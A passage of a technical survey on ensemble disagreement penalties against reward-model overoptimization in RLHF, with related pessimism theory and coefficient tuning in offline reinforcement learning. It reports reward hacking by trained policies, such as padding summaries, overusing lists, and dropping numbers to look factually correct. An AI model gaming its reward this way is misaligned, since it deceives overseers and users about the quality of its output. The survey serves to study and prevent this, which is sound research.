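With members of 3 billion parameters, no ensemble's score declined even at a KL coefficient of 0.01, while the single model's score fell slightly, from 2.32 to 2.25. The best score in that setting was 2.69, from the ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds, with k = 1. The same ensemble scored 2.65 with k = 0.

The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared the answers using a separate language model that had not been trained on that data. These comparisons also favored ensembles over single models, but they showed more reward hacking in policy training, with win rates falling as the policy moved away from the starting model.

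### Reward hacking that the ensembles did not remove

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for features that became far more common in the policies' answers than in the training data. They found several that all or most members rewarded:

- In dialogues, the share of answers in the form of a list rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage that they shared with the original post.
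- News summaries trained for factual correctness became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

The data showed these preferences weakly, if at all. For example, people slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and training amplified this preference until the summaries were far longer than those people had judged. The ensemble members learned the same weak patterns and extrapolated them in the same way, so their disagreement did not reveal the errors they shared.

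These measurements used the plain mean of an ensemble with varied pretraining. They show that averaging doesn't remove the problem, but they test a penalty only indirectly. The tendency to write lists reached 50% in the policies of three of the five members, so taking the minimum or using a larger k might help. Summary length grew substantially for all five, so there was little disagreement about length to penalize.

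Coste and colleagues found that pessimism nearly eliminated overoptimization, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles only reduced it and that the plain mean was usually enough. The labels may explain much of the difference. Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of their labels at random, which creates errors that vary between members, and a penalty on disagreement works well on those. Human preferences contain systematic tendencies, such as a liking for longer summaries, that every member learns, so the penalty does less to correct them.

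### Ensembles of low-rank adapters

Pretraining five language models is too expensive for most teams, and even five fine-tuned copies need a lot of memory. Low-rank adapters need much less. Zhai and colleagues used five adapters. Together with the other trained parts, these made up 4.53% of the parameters in a 350-million-parameter model and 1.25% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

To make the adapters differ, they stack the members' first adapter matrices vertically and reward a high nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. The stack's rank rises when members use different directions, and is no higher than one member's when they are identical, because the rows repeat. The nuclear norm is a substitute for the rank that training can optimise. They divide the norm by the overall size of the matrix's entries so that larger weights alone don't raise it.

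Their training also differs from an ordinary ensemble's in that the loss depends only on the mean of the members' scores. Adding 2 to one member's score for an answer and subtracting 2 from another's leaves the loss unchanged, even for an answer in the training data. Since the members don't each have to fit the data, their disagreement may not be small where data are dense, so the usual checks on held-out data are especially important.

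The penalty still helped. Zhai and colleagues trained a summarizing policy on the same adapter ensemble with and without the penalty, over four random seeds. When the reward was the plain ensemble mean, the gold score fell markedly during training. When they subtracted k standard deviations (computed by dividing by N), the gold score no longer declined and ended higher, although the learned score was lower. This comparison isolates the effect of the penalty better than most, but Zhai and colleagues don't give the value of k.

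They also subtract the running average of disagreement over all earlier answers from each new answer's disagreement. At any moment this shifts every answer's reward by the same amount, so it neither changes which answer scores highest nor removes the constant that each ensemble member adds to its rewards for a given prompt.

Other designs that save compute lose more of the benefits of an ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews earlier work, including a comparison in which adapter ensembles resisted reward hacking better than several linear output layers on one shared network. It also lists methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one. An averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, but it gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

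### Small ensembles against one larger model

The money for an ensemble could instead pay for a larger reward model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two. For best-of-64 on summaries, an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models (1.1 billion in total), with the plain mean and varied pretraining, reached 72.1%, while a single 770-million-parameter model reached 79.2%. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models reached 85.0%, about the same as a single 3-billion-parameter model at 85.3%. On dialogues, this larger ensemble did better than the 3-billion-parameter model, with 79.2% against 77.9%.

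Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compared three reward models of 3 billion parameters with one of 7 billion. They get the uncertainty of the single model from its last layer, which turns an answer into a list of numbers e before computing the score. Their measure is

u = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

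where M adds up the products eeᵀ for all the answers in the training data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the scale. The measure is small when many training answers had a similar e. If n training answers all had exactly the same e, with length 1, u would be about b/√n, like the penalty based on counting trials.

With a 13-billion-parameter gold model, u rose during policy training as the gap between the learned score and the gold score grew, on both dialogues and summaries. Disagreement among the three small models did not rise steadily with the gap on summaries, and five small models did no better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that 3-billion-parameter models can't represent the preferences well enough.

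They then trained policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human annotators compare the answers. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for a policy trained with u as a penalty on each answer.

| Opponent | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO with the single larger model | +6.5 | +20 |
| PPO with the penalised ensemble of three smaller models | +8.5 | +38 |

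Zhang and colleagues' own method, the strongest in their paper, beat the penalised ensemble by at least as much as it beat ordinary PPO. This suggests that the ensemble did no better than a single larger model without a penalty, and it may have done worse on summaries. The ensemble's members were less than half the size of that model, so the result doesn't show that disagreement is a poor signal when the members are as large as the single model. An adapter ensemble did worse against Zhang and colleagues' method than the ensemble of separate models did, losing by 46.5 points on dialogues and 68 on summaries. An independent comparison would be useful, since Zhang and colleagues were testing a method they had proposed.

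### The worst case for each answer or for the whole policy

Zhang and colleagues' strongest method, AdvPO, applies pessimism to the policy's average score instead of to each answer's score. To illustrate the difference with an ensemble, suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and two members score them as follows.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
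| Member 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Lowest score for each answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging the minimum score for each answer gives the policy a value of 2. But neither member's own average is below 4, so using 2 means trusting each member only where it is the more pessimistic one. The lowest of the members' averages is always at least as high as the average of the lowest scores. This difference resembles the one between summing a critic's deviations at each step and taking the deviation of the whole return.

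AdvPO uses a range of plausible weights for the reward model's last layer instead of separate ensemble members, and trains the policy against the worst weights in that range. It also subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, which cancels the constant that the preference data do not determine. The worst weights are therefore those that give the policy the smallest advantage over the reference. AdvPO beat the answer-by-answer penalty with the same u by 11.5 points on dialogues and 37 on summaries. The reference answers explain part of this improvement, since removing them made AdvPO worse on both tasks.

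The approach also has the drawback that a few badly overrated answers can go unnoticed in an average, while a penalty on each answer would catch them. Best-of-n selection needs a score for each candidate answer because it returns only one of them.

### Eight-billion-parameter members

Sun and colleagues tested five reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, by using them to train a policy with 3 billion parameters. A separate language model compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. Sun and colleagues followed Coste and colleagues in setting λ = 0.5, although their reward models and data were different.

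| Reward used in training | Training steps before the peak | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble, λ = 0.5 | 896 | 47.8% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 960 | 54.7% |

All three ensembles delayed the decline by 40%, but none changed the highest win rate by much. The plain mean delayed the decline as long as the two pessimistic rules did, so the delay seems to come from averaging. The minimum reached the highest win rate of the three, but it was only 1.2 points above a single model's. Using an ensemble therefore made it less important to stop training at the right moment, but it hardly improved the policy, and scoring took five times as much compute.

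Sun and colleagues' own method trains one network to give a mean and a standard deviation for each score. It penalizes the average overlap (from 0 to 1) between an answer's score distribution and those of other answers, rather than the standard deviation itself. A coefficient of 10 worked well, 0 gave roughly the same result as an ordinary reward model, and 50 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy. Because the overlap is on a different scale from the standard deviation, these coefficients aren't values of k.

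They also compared the two uncertainty measures. The ensemble's disagreement was about the same on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese text and Japanese text, while the overlap was higher on the unfamiliar material. If this holds generally, a penalty on disagreement won't increase when the text is unfamiliar. But disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of five raw scores, and each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, which could have masked a difference between ordinary chat and the other text. The reward model also doesn't always score unfamiliar text wrongly.

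In another test, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels and found that ensemble disagreement didn't track the amount of noise. This is less of a problem for the penalty, because label noise is aleatoric uncertainty.

### Answers that leave the training data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much accuracy a reward model loses as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. They trained the reward model both to score the answers in that data and to predict each next token, or word-piece, in them. An answer counts as supported if every token in it is possible under the training data. They collected answers throughout policy training and checked the reward model's comparisons against a gold model. The reward model was right 75.9% of the time on supported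 answers, about as often as on its test set, and 58.1% of the time on unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew during policy training.

Dai and colleagues therefore penalise tokens that the data don't support, instead of penalising disagreement. They train a critic for the language model and assign the lowest possible value to any unsupported token. This leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged, provided that the policy chooses only supported tokens. An ensemble penalty, by contrast, also lowers the scores of familiar answers when the ensemble members disagree about them.

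This approach resembles the regularizers that helped critics trained on narrow data. It can work when ensemble members share an error, since it doesn't depend on their spread, but it also rejects an unfamiliar answer that every member would score correctly. Even if the data support each token, they may not support the whole answer. For example, a summary could be twice as long as any in the data, even though each word is a likely continuation of the text before it.

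### Larger reward models and stronger optimization

Larger reward models are less vulnerable to overoptimization even without an ensemble. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiments, halving the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered a policy's score by 1.38 points when its single reward model had 220 million parameters, but raised it by 0.30 points when the reward model had 3 billion. An ensemble still helped at 3 billion, mostly through averaging and varied pretraining. The evidence for adding a penalty (k > 0) with larger members is mixed. The penalty added about 7 points to the win rate in Coste and colleagues' policy training at 1.3 billion parameters, slightly lowered most best-of-n results at 3 billion, and made almost no difference at 8 billion with λ = 0.5.

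These experiments differ in several ways at once. Some used labels from a gold model and others used labels from people, and only the experiments on smaller models covered a wide range of coefficients. None used ensemble members with more than 8 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* went up to 32 billion but didn't train a policy.

Stronger optimization makes shared errors matter more at every size, and new labels can help correct those errors when a larger k doesn't. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed and left open how ensembles would perform if people kept labelling the policy's new answers. Disagreement might then help people choose which answers to label, although Gleave and Irving found it no better than choosing at random when the ensemble members shared their pretraining.

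## What theory says about the size of the coefficient

Most of the coefficients so far came from trial and error. In theory, the penalty should be just large enough to cover the error in every estimate the program might act on. If it covers these errors, the possible loss has a simple limit. But coefficients that are provably large enough tend to be much larger than those that work in practice.

### What a valid penalty guarantees

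Suppose each option has an estimate m and a disagreement s, and no estimate is off by more than q·s. The program picks W, the option with the highest m − k·s, while B is the option with the highest true value. Because W has the highest score, B's estimate exceeds W's by at most k(s_B − s_W). B's true value is at most q·s_B above its estimate, and W's is at most q·s_W below. Adding these up gives

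loss ≤ q(s_B + s_W) + k(s_B − s_W).

When k equals q, the terms in s_W cancel and the loss is at most 2q·s_B. This bound depends only on how uncertain the best option is, however many poorly recorded options compete with it. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove this case in one line and believe it was already folklore.

The formula also gives the largest possible loss at other values of k. In the earlier example, the usual dose has a disagreement of 0.2 and the triple dose 2.0. If errors can reach three times the disagreement (q = 3), the losses are as follows.

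| k | Usual dose is better, program picks triple | Triple dose is better, program picks usual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| 8 | cannot happen | 21.0 |

If k is too small, the program can pick an option because its estimate has a large error, and the loss grows with that option's uncertainty. If k is too large, the program can reject a much better option because physicians rarely tried it.

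### The guarantee over many decisions

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the guarantee to sequences of decisions. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the Bellman target, subtracts a penalty Γ, and chooses the action with the highest result. The penalty is valid if, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the estimated target is within Γ of the true one for every state, action and step at once. In that case,

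loss ≤ 2 × the expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path.

For the proof, let e be the true target minus the penalised estimate. The raw estimate is within Γ of the target, and the penalty lowers it by Γ, so e lies between 0 and 2Γ. Jin and colleagues show that the loss equals the expected sum of e along the best policy's path, minus the expected sum of e along the learned policy's path, plus a term that is zero or negative if the program always takes the highest-scoring action. Since e is never negative, the loss is at most the expected sum of e along the best path, which is at most twice the expected sum of the penalties there.

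Without a penalty, e is negative wherever an estimate is too high, and the learned policy favors those places. This is the optimizer's curse, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. A valid penalty removes it.

If the penalty along the best policy's path is 0.1 a day, a patient loses at most 6 points over a thirty-day stay. This limit doesn't depend on how well the records cover doses that the best policy would never give.

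The condition has to hold everywhere because errors carry over between steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) proves by induction that the estimated values never exceed the true ones. If the next step's estimates aren't too high, the current step's targets aren't either, and a valid penalty then keeps the current estimates from being too high. A single action whose error exceeds its penalty can make the induction fail. For an ensemble, the penalty k·s would have to be at least as large as the error at every input, including any on which the members agree and are wrong. Good average coverage on held-out data doesn't establish that. The same requirement applies to learned dynamics models, for which *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the theorem.

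### Whether pessimism is the best strategy

Jin and colleagues describe their method as minimax optimal for linear models, meaning that no method has a substantially better worst case. They prove that every algorithm has some problem on which its expected loss, relative to the uncertainty along the best policy's path, is at least some constant. Their method's guarantee matches this lower bound except for constants and the penalty coefficient, so the result supports the form of the penalty but doesn't determine its size.

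It also depends on measuring the loss relative to that uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues studied a single decision between options with a fixed number of trials each, and measured the plain loss. They scored each option by its average plus α/√n, where n is its number of trials. A negative α is pessimistic, zero leaves the average unchanged, and a positive α is optimistic. Every α in a range centered on zero has a worst-case loss within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The worst case depends on the option with the fewest trials, and no adjustment makes up for its missing data. In the table of doses, the larger of the two losses is smallest at k = 0.

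Individual problems can still strongly favour one strategy. Pessimism does well if the data include many trials of a good option, and optimism does well if they include many trials of all the bad options, because a rarely tried option is then probably good. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there are problems on which another algorithm with a near-optimal worst case does better by a factor that grows without limit as the data increase.

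Pessimism has an advantage when there are many options. Suppose five of ten options, picked at random, have unlimited trials and the others have one each. Xiao and colleagues' upper bound on the loss is then lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 99.6% of the draws. This compares bounds rather than actual losses, but their simulations showed a similar pattern. With two options, pessimism and optimism each did better on half of the problems, and pessimism's share grew as the number of options rose.

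Xiao and colleagues then divided the loss by how hard it is to estimate the best option's value. By this measure, pessimism is nearly optimal, while the plain average and optimism can be arbitrarily worse. A large loss counts for less when the data contain little information about the best option. That is reasonable for a hospital whose physicians usually choose good doses, but less convincing when nobody knows whether the records include a good dose.

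Rashidinejad and colleagues found that another strategy can beat pessimism even when the data are good. If the best option makes up more than half of the records, the program can pick the most common option. With 50 records and the best dose in 80% of them on average, their bound on the chance that this fails is about 0.00001. The bound for pessimism shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of records. But they also proved that pessimism achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when there are several types of patient and the right choice depends on the type.

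### A coefficient for linear models

In a linear model, the value of a dose is a weighted sum of d known features φ. Jin and colleagues' penalty, like the one Zhang and colleagues used for reward models, is a coefficient times the width √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Here Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records, with a constant ν added to each diagonal entry. If each feature marks one of d separate options, the width for an option with n records is 1/√(n + ν).

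For a single regression, a standard choice of coefficient comes from work by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári in 2011. It is called a confidence radius:

radius = √ν + r_max · √(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + n/(νd))).

Here n is the total number of records, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and r_max bounds the size of both the rewards and the noise. The formula assumes that the feature vectors and the true weight vector have length at most 1. The first term covers the bias from shrinking the weights towards zero, and the second covers the noise.

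For d = 100, n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and ν = r_max = 1, the two terms under the root are 6.0 and 621.7. The root is 25.05, so the radius is about 26. The radius depends mostly on d, the number of features. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises the radius only to 26.2, while changing d to 10 lowers it to 10.5 and changing d to 1,000 raises it to 63.8.

A coefficient of 26 can make the scores useless. Suppose the 50,000 records are spread evenly over 100 separate doses, with rewards between 0 and 1. Each dose has 500 records and a width of 0.045, so its penalty is 1.16. This is more than the largest possible reward, so every score is negative. Pessimistic value iteration replaces negative scores with zero, which would leave all 100 doses tied.

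The coefficient in Jin and colleagues' theorem for many decisions is larger still. It is an unspecified constant times dH√log(2dHK/ξ), where d is the number of features, H is the number of steps and K is the number of recorded sequences. With 100 features, thirty days, 50,000 patient stays and ξ = 0.05, this comes to about 14,000 times the constant. The coefficient is this large partly because the program estimates the value of the next state from the same data, so the proof has to cover every value function that the program might have learned. Using separate records for each step reduces the factor d to √d, but leaves each step with a thirtieth of the data.

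### Why values of k from 1 to 8 can still work

The radius multiplies the width, which is not in units of reward, while k multiplies the disagreement, which is. In a Bayesian linear regression with noise of standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of a predicted value is σ times the width. So a radius of 26 corresponds to k = 26/σ, which equals 26 only if σ is 1.

If σ is 0.25 and r_max stays at 1, the radius corresponds to k = 104. Replacing r_max with the actual noise scale lowers the radius to 7.3, which still corresponds to k = 29. The noise scale therefore matters when converting one coefficient to the other, but it doesn't explain why values from 1 to 8 work in practice.

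More of the difference comes from how much the bound has to cover. The table gives the k needed for 95% confidence when disagreement is perfectly calibrated. It leaves out the √ν term and assumes Gaussian noise.

| What the bound covers | k |
|---|---|
| One option chosen in advance | 1.6 |
| 1,000 options chosen in advance | 3.9 |
| A million options chosen in advance | 5.3 |
| Every combination of 100 features, with the recorded actions chosen in advance | 11.2 |
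| The same, when earlier outcomes may have influenced the recorded actions | 25.1 |

The linear radius covers all combinations of features, most of which no patient and dose will ever have. A k of 5.3 would be enough to cover a million specific options. This makes the values used in practice plausible, but it doesn't prove they bound the error, since neural networks' disagreement is rarely calibrated and researchers chose k because the resulting policies scored well.

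### PBRL and its two coefficients

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) connect the linear penalty to an ensemble in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In their linear model, which has a Gaussian prior on its weights and Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, the posterior standard deviation of an action's value equals the width. So if the critics behave like samples from the posterior, k times their disagreement estimates the penalty in Jin and colleagues' theorem.

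Their method, PBRL, trains ten critics, each with its own targets, and calculates disagreement by dividing by N. It uses one coefficient for familiar actions and another for unfamiliar ones:

- For a recorded action, the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action, after subtracting k_in times the critics' disagreement about that next action.
- At each recorded state, the program also samples ten actions from the current policy, which may be unfamiliar. A critic's target for such an action is its own current value minus k_out times the disagreement, or zero if the result is negative.

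The policy then maximises the lowest of the critics' values. Bai and colleagues used these coefficients:

| Coefficient | Walking robots | Simulated hand |
|---|---|---|
| k_in | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| k_out | 5.0, falling to 0.2 during training | 0.01 |

These numbers are hard to compare with k in a single subtraction, because k_out applies repeatedly to a value it has already lowered, so a small k_out can add up to a large penalty. Suppose five critics value the triple dose at 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11, and k_out is 0.2. Their disagreement is 2, so each critic's target is 0.4 below its current value. If the critics fitted these targets exactly, their mean would fall from 8 to 7.6, but their disagreement would stay at 2, and the next round would subtract another 0.4. The decline stops when the values reach the zero limit, when disagreement falls, or when training the same networks on the recorded data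 keeps the values from falling further.

The ablations show that PBRL needs the penalty on unfamiliar actions. It performed poorly without samples of these actions, while even two per state helped greatly. Bai and colleagues also tried replacing the samples with penalties on large weights, limits on how sharply the network's output can change, and low initial values, but none of these worked. When they set the target for unfamiliar actions to zero, the values of recorded actions collapsed towards zero too.

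The best coefficient depended on the data. A constant k_out of 1.0 worked best among 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 on recordings of a single partly trained policy, while 0.1 and 0.01 did well on recordings from many stages of training, which cover more actions. Bai and colleagues decreased k_out during training to suit both. k_in hardly mattered on the single-policy data, but values from 0.0001 to 0.01 worked best on the mixed data. Subtracting the penalty from the immediate reward instead of the next value didn't help, since the critics' estimates already differ little for recorded actions.

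PBRL averaged 74.4 on the walking robots, compared with 67.4 for CQL, and adding fixed random functions to its critics raised the average to 76.7. These results support the method, but the theorem doesn't fully explain them. For unfamiliar actions, the theorem requires the true Bellman target, which depends on outcomes that nobody recorded. PBRL uses the critic's own penalised value instead, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

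### A variance weight from the KL coefficient

When a language model trains against a reward model, someone has already chosen a KL coefficient β. Hahami and colleagues derive the variance weight λ from it. They treat an answer's reward r as uncertain, with a distribution p, and imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favourable distribution q. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence of q from p. The cautious score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

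score = min over q of { average of r under q + β · KL(q ‖ p) }.

If p is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the adversary's best choice is to shift the mean down without changing the spread. A shift of t lowers the average reward by t and costs βt²/(2s²). The total change, −t + βt²/(2s²), is lowest at t = s²/β, where it equals −s²/(2β). Therefore

score = m − s²/(2β), which means λ = 1/(2β).

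For any other distribution, the adversary multiplies the probability of each reward by e^(−r/β) and rescales. The score is then −β times the logarithm of the average of e^(−r/β) under p. We can apply this formula directly to an ensemble by treating its members' predictions as equally likely rewards. As β grows, the larger penalty on changing the distribution keeps the adversary closer to p, and the score approaches the plain mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest prediction, which gives the minimum rule.

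The table applies both formulas to predictions of 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11, whose variance is 4 when dividing by N. Hahami and colleagues divide by N − 1, which would make the Gaussian penalties 25% larger.

| KL coefficient β | Score from the members directly | Score from the Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| 1 | 6.42 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.79 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 5.16 | −12.00 |

The Gaussian formula is close when β is much larger than the disagreement and far too low when β is much smaller. Policy training often uses small values of β. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 with their ensembles, for which the formula gives λ = 50, but the values of λ they reported were 0.1 and 0.5.

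The shape of the distribution also matters. Suppose eight of ten members give an answer a score of 5 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 4 and the variance is 4, so with β = 1 the Gaussian penalty is 2.0, while the direct formula subtracts 2.4. If eight members give it 0 and two give it 5, the variance and the Gaussian penalty are the same, but the direct formula subtracts only 0.8. In this second case the Gaussian formula gives a score of −1, which is below every member's prediction.

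Hahami and colleagues say that calibration becomes essential once β fixes λ, because nobody can then tune λ to compensate for poor calibration. If the measured disagreement is half as large as it should be, the variance penalty is a quarter of its proper size. The direct formula doesn't correct an error that all the members share, because the adversary can only choose among rewards that some member predicted.

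The most questionable step is using the same β to limit how far the language model moves from its starting point in policy training and to penalize the adversary for changing the reward distribution in the derivation. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients need not be equal and set them equal for simplicity. If the adversary's penalty coefficient is c·β instead, λ is 1/(2cβ). With a KL coefficient of β = 0.01, getting λ = 0.5 would require c = 100. Someone still has to choose c, so the derivation doesn't remove the free coefficient.

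Another argument for the link does not assume an adversary. Policy training multiplies an answer's probability by e^(score/β). If the score is the true reward plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation s, the error multiplies this factor by e^(s²/(2β²)) on average, and subtracting s²/(2β) from the score cancels that inflation exactly. Here the score is the ensemble's mean, so with five independent, unbiased members, s² is a fifth of the variance among members, and λ would be 1/(10β).

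Even whether disagreement should lower or raise the score depends on an assumption. Hahami and colleagues give a second, Bayesian derivation that weights each answer by the average of e^(r/β) over its plausible rewards. High rewards dominate that average, so in the Gaussian case the score becomes m + s²/(2β), a bonus as large as the penalty. They choose the adversarial version because they want to prevent reward hacking. They report no experiments comparing λ = 1/(2β) with a tuned value.

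## Choosing the coefficient by search

Theory does not determine the coefficient k, so researchers train policies with several values and keep the value whose policy scores best. Reported values range from 0.0001 to 8. Much of that range comes from differences in what k multiplies and how often the program applies it.

### Reported values side by side

| Method and tasks | Reported setting | Equivalent k | What the researchers tuned |
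|---|---|---|---|
| MSG, mazes | k = 4 or 8, with 4 or 64 critics | 4 or 8 | k and the regularizer weight α (0 to 1), for each dataset |
| SAC-N, walking robots and simulated hand | N = 10 to 500 | 1.54 to 3.04, if the critics are independent and Gaussian | N, mostly for each robot |
| MOPO, walking robots | A weight on the largest standard deviation that any dynamics model predicts | None, because the weight converts units of state into reward | The weight and the length of simulated episodes, for each dataset |
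| PBRL, walking robots and simulated hand | k_in = 0.01 and k_out = 5 falling to 0.2 for the robots; 0.0001 and 0.01 for the hand | None, because k_out lowers the same value repeatedly | Both coefficients, for each group of tasks |
| Reward-model ensembles of Coste and colleagues | λ = 0.5, with five members | Half the disagreement on each answer | λ once, and the KL coefficient for each scoring rule |

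PBRL uses a coefficient of 0.0001 and MSG uses 4, but these numbers don't show which method is more cautious, because PBRL's policy also maximises the lowest of ten critics' values.

A reported value also depends on which values the researchers tried. For the mazes and the walking robots, Ghasemipour and colleagues tried MSG only with k = 4 and k = 8. With 64 critics, k = 4 did better on six of the nine maze datasets and k = 8 on the other three, but these results don't show how well k = 1 or k = 2 would have done. An and colleagues chose SAC-N's ensemble for the hopper from 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 critics. They later ran a wider sweep, starting at 2 critics, to find the smallest ensemble that did about as well.

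### Why a value does not carry over

The best k is roughly the average overestimate on the program's likely choices divided by the disagreement, so it changes when only one of them changes. For example, worse calibration can shrink the disagreement without changing the overestimate, and k then has to rise.

How the ensemble is built has a similar effect. On the hopper data from a partly trained policy, An and colleagues lowered the nominal k that the task needed from 3.04 to 2.25 only by adding the term that pushes the critics' gradients apart. The number of critics also matters for MSG. Between 4 and 64 critics, the best combination of k and α changed on six of the nine maze datasets, and k itself changed on three. This evidence is weaker, because α often changed as well and the scores are noisy.

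Data coverage can change both the overestimate and the disagreement. An and colleagues tried five weights η on their gradient term, using the same robot and 50 critics each time. A weight of 0 worked best on data from a random policy but failed on data from an expert.

Still, a weight of 1 worked well on most of the six hopper datasets. It averages 89.3 across them, and picking the best weight for each raises the average to 92.6. Nearly all of that difference comes from the random policy's data. A weight may therefore be reusable on similar new data if the robot, method and ensemble stay the same, which is a much smaller step than moving it to another domain.

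The horizon matters because penalties on each step accumulate, so a k that suits short episodes can be far too large for long ones.

Stronger optimization raises the overestimate even if the ensemble stays the same. With independent Gaussian errors, choosing among a thousand equally good options instead of ten roughly doubles the average overestimate. For a language model, the KL coefficient also limits optimization, so it interacts with the penalty. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, the plain mean reached its best final score at a KL coefficient of 0.1, while the minimum and the variance penalty did best at 0.01. A search that fixes the KL coefficient first can therefore pick a different λ from one that varies both.

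The best λ also changes with the units of reward, whereas the best k does not.

### Running the search

A search over k can go in this order:

1. Fix the reward scale, the discount factor, the ensemble, the placement of the penalty and the number of training steps. Training length belongs on this list because disagreement on unfamiliar actions can keep growing for a long time. An and colleagues trained for 3 million steps, while Bai and colleagues trained PBRL for 1 million.
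2. Start with a cautious value, such as k = 8 when each critic has its own targets. Under a shared target, start lower, because the penalty recurs at every step. Check that the predicted values stay within the possible range.
3. Try a coarse grid in which each value is half the one before, such as 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and include 0 to see whether the penalty helps at all. Under the minimum rule, vary N in large steps, because the nominal k grows slowly with N.
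4. Train each value with at least two random seeds and drop the values that clearly fail.
5. Relax the penalty for as long as the policy improves. If the best value is at the end of the grid, extend the grid.
6. Train the best two or three values again with new seeds, and judge them only on those runs. If several neighbouring values do equally well, take one from the middle.

Ghasemipour and colleagues follow the same order in their published workflow for MSG, but they look for a suitable range of the regularizer weight α before lowering k, then adjust α again if necessary.

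Their maze experiments suggest that a larger k calls for a smaller α, since both add pessimism. They also suggest that very small ensembles gain more from a positive α, but with more than one critic, an α of 0 did better than one that was too large. Four critics gave good results but were more sensitive to the settings, especially on the harder mazes. A small ensemble may therefore save computation in each run but need more runs to find good settings.

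PBRL relaxes its penalty over a single training run because both the value estimates and the ensemble disagreement are inaccurate early on. Someone still has to choose where the schedule starts and ends.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Scores can vary more between seeds than between coefficients. On the hopper data from a partly trained policy, PBRL averaged 75.3 over five seeds with a standard deviation of 31.2, so the standard error of that average is about 14 points. A second coefficient that averaged 85 might be no better.

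Choosing the best average also brings back the optimizer's curse, this time among values of k. Suppose eight settings are equally good and the scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10. With two seeds per setting, the highest average is about 10 points too high, and with five seeds it is still about 6 points too high.

Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes this bias. For their second set of simulated robots, Ghasemipour and colleagues first tried k = 1, 2, 4 and 8, each with α at 0 and 0.5, using two seeds, and then trained the best setting with five new ones. For the mazes, they instead report the average over seeds for the best of eight settings. Those scores are probably somewhat too high, but hardly by enough to explain MSG's 20-point lead over IQL.

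### Searching with a learned dynamics model

Penalties on simulated rewards involve more interacting settings, including the measure of uncertainty. If five models predict 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11 for a reading, their standard deviation (dividing by N) is 2, while the largest distance between two predictions is 6. The same weight gives a penalty three times as large under the second measure.

The best weight also depends on the length of the simulated episodes. Suppose disagreement is 0.1 at the first simulated step and doubles at each later one. The total is 0.1 over one step and 3.1 over five. A weight tuned on single steps may therefore keep the policy from using longer simulations at all.

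Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) compared several measures of uncertainty in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and examined how each depends on the number of models and the length of simulated episodes. They then searched for good combinations of settings with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next setting. The best combinations differed greatly from those earlier researchers had chosen by hand, and performed much better. Tuning only the penalty weight, with the other settings copied from an earlier method, can therefore miss the better combinations.

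### The main objection

Offline learning is meant for cases where nobody can try out a half-trained policy. But the searches behind MSG, SAC-N and PBRL involved running each setting's policy in the simulator to evaluate it. For each maze dataset and ensemble size, Ghasemipour and colleagues tested eight settings with five seeds and 100 episodes per run, for a total of 4,000 episodes. In a hospital, that would mean 4,000 patient stays under untested policies, including those from settings that performed badly.

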